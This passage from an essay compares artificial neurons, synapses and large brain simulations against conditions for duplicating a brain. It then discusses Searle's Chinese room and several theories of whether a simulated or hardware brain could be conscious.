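Here s is the strength of a synapse, d is the concentration of dopamine, and c is the activity of an enzyme. The enzyme becomes active when the two cells fire close together, and its activity then fades. If it fades with a time constant of one second, c is still at 37% of its peak when dopamine arrives a second late, so the synapse still changes. This lets a reward strengthen the connections that led to it. In Keene's device the nearest thing to c is the voltage pulse, which stops abruptly. Dopamine that arrives after the pulse has no lasting effect unless another pulse follows.

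Brinz gives Keene's device as an example of a dopamine-mediated synapse. But the condition Brinz derives from the model requires synapses to be mediated by both dopamine and enzymes, and Keene's device has no enzyme.

Keene's device only receives dopamine, but an artificial neuron described by Nanyang Technological University (2022) also releases it. A carbon sensor detects dopamine from living rat cells, a memristor processes the signal, and a gel releases dopamine when heated. A living cell instead releases dopamine when calcium enters it, and can make more. *An organic brain-inspired platform with neurotransmitter closed-loop control, actuation and reinforcement learning* describes another device, which strengthens its artificial synapse with dopamine and weakens it with hydrogen peroxide, though biological synapses don't usually weaken this way.

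### Organic neurons

The plastic strip in Keene's device is part of an organic electrochemical transistor. *Nanoenabled Trainable Systems* explains that ions from the liquid soak into the plastic and change how well it conducts. Engineers can build a spiking neuron from several of these transistors. In each transistor, ions act as the gate for an electronic current, whereas in a living neuron proteins act as gates for a current carried by ions.

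P. C. Harikesh and colleagues connected such a neuron to a Venus flytrap and used its current to change the plant's response. A flytrap doesn't need very precise timing, since it normally closes after two touches within about twenty seconds. Biological neurons need more precision. *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency* lists firing rates from 0.2 spikes a second in some respiratory neurons to several hundred in auditory ones. Artificial neurons made of organic materials tend to be slow because ions take time to soak in. A later version from Harikesh's group reached nearly 100 spikes a second, fast enough to match many biological neurons but not the fastest auditory ones.

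This slowness matters less when reproducing a heart muscle cell, whose voltage stays high for a few tenths of a second at each beat. *An organic artificial cardiomyocyte* (Gao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an organic device that reproduces a fast sodium current and slower calcium and potassium currents, with their timing matched to that of real heart cells. The device synchronized with electrical signals from living heart cells. Gao and colleagues describe this as a move from purely computational simulation towards "biorealistic hardware emulation". That description is fair for the cell's voltage, but the device doesn't reproduce its contraction.

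### Silver ions and biological voltages

Another group of artificial neurons uses silver. *Memristors with Biomaterials for Biorealistic Neuromorphic Applications* describes how silver atoms at one electrode each lose an electron and become ions. The ions move through a thin layer of material, then each regain an electron and turn back into metal. The metal forms a filament across the layer, and the resistance suddenly drops. In the kind used for neurons, the filament breaks up by itself when the voltage falls.

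Engineers can connect such a memristor to a capacitor to produce spikes, as *Memristor-Based Spiking Neuromorphic Systems Toward Brain-Inspired Perception and Computing* explains. The memristor does the same job as the neon lamp does in a relaxation oscillator.

Most memristors of this type need 200 to 2,000 millivolts to switch, whereas a neuron's spike is about 100 millivolts high. Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst lowered the switching voltage to a neuron's level with protein nanowires, which the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* uses to pass electrons to metals. *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported switching at 40 to 100 millivolts. In *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces*, 117 devices switched at 65 millivolts on average, with a standard deviation of 14.

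In 2025 the group built a neuron around such a memristor. According to the news site Refractor, the memristor switches at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 nanoamps. Multiplying these gives about 0.1 nanowatts, roughly half of an average neuron's share of the brain's 17 watts. This figure excludes the rest of the circuit and its power supply.

The energy stored in a capacitor is proportional to the square of its voltage, so if each spike empties the capacitor, running at a tenth of the voltage uses a hundredth of the energy per spike. A 100-picofarad capacitor, for example, stores 18 picojoules at 600 millivolts and 0.18 picojoules at 60 millivolts.

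The team also used the artificial neuron to detect changes in the electrical signals of living heart muscle cells. This is useful, but the device was monitoring cells, not replacing a neuron. According to Refractor, the device isn't ready for use inside a living organism.

The voltages match for unrelated reasons. A neuron's voltage depends mainly on sodium and potassium, while the memristor's depends on how easily silver ions turn back into metal. *Bioinspired Bio-voltage Memristors* explains that the nanowires catalyze this step.

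A 2025 artificial neuron from the University of Southern California also depends on silver ions, which move through an oxide. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* tested a related design, in which clusters of silver atoms form the filament. It compared the device's firing with recordings from three areas of the cortex in awake macaques, and found that one artificial neuron could imitate the irregular firing in each area. The matches are less surprising because the researchers could adjust the voltage, the temperature and the circuit to get each one. The device wasn't connected to the monkeys' neurons, so the experiment didn't test whether it could work with them.

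Sodium and potassium ions carry the current that makes a neuron's spike, whereas silver ions form a bridge that electrons from a power supply then cross. *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron* says that controlling ions the way a neuron's channels do is "far beyond the capabilities of current artificial systems".

Some experiments imitate the neuron's membrane more closely. Chirimuuta mentions non-living membranes with structures like ion channels, which Joseph Najem and colleagues used in 2018 to imitate a synapse. In *Concealing Organic Neuromorphic Devices with Neuronal‐Inspired Supported Lipid Bilayers* (2024), Ausilio, Lubrano and colleagues coated an organic device with a fatty film modelled on a neuron's membrane, to improve its contact with living cells.

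### Making living neurons fire

In April 2026, engineers led by Mark Hersam at Northwestern University published one of the clearest recent demonstrations of an artificial neuron working with living neurons. The device is printed with two electronic inks and uses neither moving ions nor neurotransmitters. Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* explains that one ink contains flakes of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor, and the other contains graphene, a conductor. Current breaks down leftover polymer in the ink unevenly, until the current flows through one narrow path. This produces a sudden response, and the device can fire single spikes, steady trains or bursts.

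The team applied these spikes to slices of mouse cerebellum and made living neurons fire. The Brighter Side of News' *Printed artificial neurons can communicate with living brain cells* identifies the neurons as Purkinje neurons, a major type of cell in that part of the brain. Hersam said that earlier artificial neurons made from organic materials had spiked too slowly, and those made from metal oxides too fast.

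In Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, Hersam says the aim is to mimic the brain "as faithfully as possible". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the spikes have a suitable shape and duration for exciting these cells. A signal generator producing the same spikes should excite the cells too. In the test the university describes, signals went only from the device to the tissue, although its headline says that the neurons "communicate" with brain cells. The electronic neuron in the lobster passed a harder test, because it also responded to the living cells.

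*Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* describes an earlier experiment in which Elvira Juzekaeva and colleagues used an organic memristive device to link two living neurons in slices of rat brain. The neurons had no natural connection to each other. At first, spikes in one cell produced only a small voltage change in the other. Repeated stimulation gradually lowered the device's resistance, and when it had fallen by about half, the second cell fired reliably. Like a synapse, the connection grew stronger with use, but it worked without any neurotransmitter. According to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, such devices still do not fully replicate a synapse's key behaviours.

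### How the verdicts differ from silicon's

Their chemistry doesn't help these devices pass the same-equations test, because the test doesn't depend on what carries the charge. Silicon may even do better on this test. Researchers have compared silver neurons with living ones mainly by the size, energy and pattern of their spikes, whereas Nogaret's group fitted a circuit's equations to a recorded voltage from moment to moment.

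Under the same-quantities test, Keene's device shares one more quantity with a biological neuron than a silicon neuron does, because it contains a real concentration of dopamine, which a silicon neuron would represent by a voltage. The nanowire neuron adds no new quantity, since a silicon neuron already has a real voltage, but its voltage is closer to a biological neuron's. Using silver ions doesn't help a device meet the test, because no standard model of a neuron has a variable for silver.

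The Nanyang neuron can affect living cells by releasing dopamine, which acts on their receptors in ways that an electrode's current can't fully replace. The nanowire neuron's lower voltage might also make it easier to connect to living cells without an amplifier.

The inner process is harder to judge. Brinz requires a duplicate brain to work by transporting ions. A silver neuron meets that condition if it is taken literally, but a phone battery transports ions too. In a fuller account of the process, Brinz mentions voltage-gated channels and differences in ion concentration that the cell actively maintains. The silver and organic neurons don't meet this fuller condition, and neither does silicon.

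### Whether duplication comes in degrees

Brinz observes that each condition for duplicating a brain, except perhaps the right connections, seems to be met by some existing technology. No single machine comes close to meeting them all. Meeting the conditions separately doesn't mean engineers are most of the way to duplicating a brain, because one machine would have to meet them all together.

For a given model and margin of error, a device either duplicates its target or doesn't. But one device duplicates more of a neuron than another if it meets every condition the other meets and at least one more. For example, an artificial synapse that only detected dopamine would duplicate more of a biological synapse if it could also release dopamine.

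We can't rank Keene's synapse and the Northwestern neuron in this way. Keene's synapse responds to dopamine but needs two-second pulses, while the Northwestern neuron produces realistic spikes but doesn't involve dopamine. To give each an overall score, we would have to decide how much timing matters compared with chemistry. Someone trying to restore a rhythm would care most about timing, but someone testing an antipsychotic drug would need receptors.

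Some conditions also matter only in combination. In the learning rule, the change in a synapse depends on enzyme activity multiplied by dopamine, so losing either one stops learning entirely. Chirimuuta thinks a system's abilities can depend weakly or strongly on its material, and expects the brain to be near the strong end. If that is right, a device could match many of a neuron's features and still lack most of its abilities.

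An artificial neuron with perfect chemistry could still lack the right connections. In trials that began in the late 1980s and 1990s, surgeons put dopamine neurons from human fetuses into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. Some patients improved, but others developed involuntary movements, possibly because the new cells supplied dopamine unevenly. The transplanted neurons released real dopamine, but they were in a different part of the brain from the cells they replaced and lacked many of those cells' usual inputs.

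## The simulated brain

Engineers have copied a single neuron's voltage quite closely, but nobody has connected enough of these copies in the right pattern to make a brain. Neuroscientists instead use numerical simulations to reproduce large parts of brains. Some of Searle's critics had this kind of program in mind when they argued that a computer could understand Chinese.

### A million neurons on sixty processors

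Brinz uses a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman to work out what a duplicate brain would need. They modelled the cortex together with the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to it. The model had a million neurons and about half a billion synapses, and it ran on a cluster of 60 processors. A review, *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, explains that the model combined 22 basic types of neuron with long-distance connections taken from scans of human brains and local circuits from the visual cortex of cats.

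Two equations describe each neuron:

C v′ = k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) − u + I

u′ = a[b(v − v_r) − u]

Here v is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the incoming current. The cell rests at v_r and has a threshold of v_t. The slower current u reacts to the voltage, and the other letters are constants. If v_r is −60 millivolts, v_t is −40, k/C is 0.007, and u and I are zero, then at −50 millivolts v changes by 0.007 × 10 × (−10), or −0.7 millivolts per millisecond, so it sinks back to rest. At −30 it rises by 2.1 millivolts per millisecond, and at −10 by 10.5, so it climbs ever faster into a spike.

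These two equations don't stop v from climbing, so the program needs a further rule that resets v to a low value as soon as it reaches a peak. In a living cell, the fall takes about a millisecond. So even a living neuron fits this model only if the margin of error is wide enough to cover the difference in how a spike ends.

Each synapse has four more equations, including the learning rule that multiplies dopamine by enzyme activity. That makes about two billion equations for the synapses and two million for the neurons.

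The simulation produced self-sustaining activity and rhythms like those recorded in human brains. It was also extremely sensitive to its starting state, which the review counts as a shortcoming. Two runs started from slightly different states wouldn't match spike for spike. Anyone comparing a candidate duplicate with this model would therefore have to compare broader features, such as the strength of each rhythm.

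### Simulating 86 billion neurons

Later simulations are more detailed or much larger. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the simulation calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in many compartments of each neuron.

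*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest brain simulation so far, run on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. An earlier simulation with the same number of neurons had fewer than half as many synapses. CerebroSim used 11.2 million processor cores, each handling about 7,700 neurons.

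Storing 100 trillion synapses takes a huge amount of memory, so Feng and colleagues have the program regenerate synapses from a fixed rule whenever it needs them. Between uses, a synapse isn't stored anywhere in the machine. Each synapse also comes out the same every time, so learning can't change it unless the computer stores the change separately. Learning did change the synapses in the much smaller 2008 model.

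CerebroSim also bundles spikes and relays them through other processors. If a spike isn't needed for a while, the program may send it early, when the network has room, and hold it until it is due in the simulation. The route and timing of a message inside the computer therefore needn't resemble those of the nerve signal it represents.

### Six conditions for a duplicate brain

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz applies the definition of a duplicate to the 2008 model. This gives six conditions, and Brinz names existing devices that seem to meet most of them:

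| Condition | Source in the model | Brinz's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons and synapses | The variables, such as voltage, current and dopamine concentration | SpiNNaker2, with up to ten million hardware "neurons" |
| 2. Neuron-like parts with spiking voltages | The neuron equations | The silicon neuron of 1991 |
| 3. Changes that depend on transporting ions | The account of ion channels behind the neuron equations | A proposed chip that computes with differences in ion concentration |
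| 4. Synapses that work through dopamine and enzymes | The learning rule | Keene's half-living synapse |
| 5. Synapses that change both briefly and lastingly | The equations for synaptic conductance and strength | Memristors |
| 6. The right connections | The model's wiring | None |

No machine comes close to meeting all six conditions at once, and some of the matches to single conditions are a little generous. SpiNNaker2 is digital, and its "neurons" are processor cores that calculate voltages. By Brinz's own argument about numbers in memory, they don't have the voltages that the first condition requires. Stanford's Neurogrid, which has about a million analog silicon neurons, would be a better example, but its synapses contain no dopamine. Keene's synapse does use dopamine but has no enzyme. The remaining matches are to the second and fifth conditions, and also the third if any device that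 works by moving ions counts.

A machine could also meet all six conditions and still be a very small brain. The 2008 model has about a tenth as many neurons as a mouse's cortex, and a duplicate relative to that model needn't have more. Brinz offers the model only as an example and expects a closer study to add further conditions. Brinz also suggests that many cognitive abilities may need only the brain's computations, not its biology, which is close to what Searle's critics had argued.

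### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Searle presented his Chinese room thought experiment to AI researchers and collected their replies. In the "brain simulator reply", which he heard at Berkeley and MIT, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker answers questions about a story. Its proponents argue that a machine running this program would surely understand the story, since otherwise we would also have to deny that the speaker does.

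Searle found this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to think that we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He answered it by changing his thought experiment so that the man in the room operates a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close. After he has turned the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end.

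Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that the man and the pipes together understand it, Searle replies that the man could work through the whole system in his imagination and still not understand a word. He concludes that the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the formal structure of the firings at the synapses but not the causal properties that let the brain produce understanding.

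Intuitions about such a system are hard to trust. If every neuron fired once a second, the man would have to operate about 100 trillion valves to reproduce one second of the speaker's thinking. At one valve a second, this would take him over three million years. Searle could fairly reply that working faster wouldn't teach the man any Chinese.

The pipes are also a poor test of a physical duplicate, because the man does the job that the students did with the candles. He consults a rulebook to set the pipes, whereas in a brain one neuron makes the next one fire. The water does almost nothing, and he could get the same answers by writing "open" and "closed" on paper. The pipes are still a fair test of strong AI, which holds that following the right program is enough.

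If we replace the man with the floats described earlier, so that the water level in one tank opens the valve to the next, Searle can no longer point to a person in the system who doesn't understand Chinese. He also can't have someone imagine the whole system instead, because imagined water doesn't lift floats. Imagining the pipes preserves their formal structure but not their physical process, so this reply works only against people who think the formal structure is enough for understanding.

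Searle would still say that the pipes understand nothing, since he thinks water is the wrong kind of stuff. He may be right, but the thought experiment no longer gives us a reason to believe him. It also doesn't show that the float-operated pipes understand Chinese.

A large network of analog silicon neurons is a similar case. According to another reply Searle collected, engineers will one day build machines with whatever causal processes a mind needs. His only objection is that this is no longer the claim he set out to refute.

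### What a mind might need

Searle adopts a version of the same-powers test when he says that a machine with a mind must have the brain's power to produce understanding. Others who deny that running a program is enough for a mind have tried to say more about what is missing.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation with symbols isn't a physical process in its own right. The voltage on a wire, for example, varies continuously, but an engineer can call anything above half a volt a 1 and anything below it a 0. On Lerchner's view, only someone who already has experiences can divide physics into meaningful states like these, so manipulating the symbols can't produce experience. An artificial system, even a non-biological one, might still be conscious because of its physical constitution.

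The next transistor along the wire responds differently to 0.9 volts and 0.1 volts, whether or not anyone has labelled the voltages. The machine therefore has real on and off states, although this doesn't give the states a meaning. Lerchner also says we don't need a finished theory of consciousness to rule out programs. That may be true, but we would need something close to one to tell whether an analog chip had the right physical constitution.

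Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, are more open to the idea that computers could be conscious. They argue that a simulation isn't enough for consciousness, because whether something is a simulation can depend on how an observer chooses to read its states. They also argue that duplication isn't necessary, but they use "duplicate" only for something with the same physical constitution as the brain. They say that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it needs *intrinsic realization*, meaning that the states in the computation must be real differences within the system and must affect how it responds when disturbed.

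They illustrate this with two memory cells, x and y, that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, x takes y's old value. Meanwhile y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. The output is whatever x holds. If both cells start at 0 and the input is a 1 followed by 0s, the output goes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

A lookup table that lists the right output for every series of inputs would behave exactly the same way. But if we hold y at 0 in the first machine after one step, its output stays at 0, while the table has no y to hold. Kanai and Ma also describe a circuit that uses new components for every step, so holding y at 0 there would require holding a whole row of components. All three devices give the same outputs, but only the machine with two lasting cells has the original's inner organization.

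This tests the inner process, described as a pattern of cause and effect, whatever the material. It is close to Chalmers's idea of an organizational invariant, with more emphasis on what happens when we intervene. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer simulating a brain could pass. The answer depends partly on the level of detail at which we compare the two, and Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing that level.

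CerebroSim's grain can affect how it responds to damage. Damaging one synapse in a living brain leaves the others intact. If a shared rule generates the simulated synapses, changing that rule would alter many of them at once, unless the programmers added an exception for just one. The simulation might therefore match a brain's activity when left alone but respond differently when someone disturbs a single synapse.

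According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Suppose two switches, A and B, are wired so that each copies the other's position once a second. If we cut either wire, we can no longer predict the pair's next state from its present one, so the pair works as a whole. If B copies A but B has no effect on A, the theory treats them as two separate things.

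A brain simulation may describe neurons that constantly affect one another, but the theory applies to the computer's own circuits, which are wired the same way whether the machine is simulating a brain or doing accounts. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 paper in which Graham Findlay, Tononi and others used the theory to argue that an ordinary computer could reproduce another system's function perfectly without reproducing its experience.

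Kanai and Ma object that treating each piece of hardware as a unit is itself an outsider's choice, because the machine's natural units might be combinations of many pieces. The theory also says that a system is conscious only at the grain where it is most integrated. If so, the computer's circuits could prevent a simulated brain at a coarser grain from being conscious. Kanai and Ma, however, allow for consciousness at several grains at once.

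Shiller's idea of enbrainment, or having dedicated physical parts, also concerns hardware. It might matter partly because a complicated object has so many states that someone could match them to the steps of almost any program. Searle argued that the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If each part of a computation needs its own lasting physical part, most of these far-fetched matches fail.

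One of Shiller's other reasons concerns personal identity. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as the physical basis of their consciousness does. If a simulated mind's work keeps moving from one processor to another, it may be hard to say that the same individual is still there.

### The same network on two machines

Suppose we simulate a network of neurons on an ordinary processor. We then build the same network out of analog silicon neurons, with a separate circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse. The chip doesn't run the program, but its voltages follow the equations that the program solves. Both machines answer questions in Chinese equally well.

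| View | What a mind needs | Ordinary processor | Analog chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's power to produce understanding | Not from running the program | Possible, but only research could show it |
| Lerchner | The right physical constitution | Not from running the program | Possible, but not because of what it computes |
| Kanai and Ma | The right causal organization, in any material | Open | Open, but easier to establish |
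| Integrated information theory | Hardware with the right causal structure | No | Possible if the wiring is right |
| Shiller | Perhaps dedicated parts | Lacks them | Has them |

Four of these views clearly give the analog chip a better chance than the processor, and Kanai and Ma's probably does too. Changing the hardware again shows that their reasons differ.

A network built from pipes and floats would keep its dedicated parts. It could also have much the same causal structure as the chip, so integrated information theory and Kanai and Ma's view would give little reason to treat the two differently. Searle would reject it because it uses water. A network built from digital circuits, one for each neuron, would still have Shiller's dedicated parts, but on Lerchner's view its symbols could no more produce experience than the processor's could.

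The tests of duplication can show whether a machine shares a given property with the brain, but not which of these properties a mind depends on. The chip's voltages follow the neuron equations and the processor's don't. This difference matters to whether the chip has a mind only if minds need such voltages. Asking the two machines wouldn't help, because they give the same answers.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much can depend on this choice. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour to the relationship between an organism and its environment. They then weight the evidence at each level by how likely that level is to be the right one. In their illustrations, which they warn are not empirical estimates, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges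 from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the weights and on how someone reads the evidence.

People who agree about how a simulated brain works can still disagree about how likely it is to be conscious, because they give different weights to theories of consciousness. Suppose they agree that the simulation performs the right computations but that its hardware has the wrong causal structure. Someone who is 80% sure that consciousness depends on computation, and otherwise thinks it depends on the hardware's causal structure, should give the simulation an 80% chance of being conscious. Someone who is only 20% sure should give it a 20% chance.
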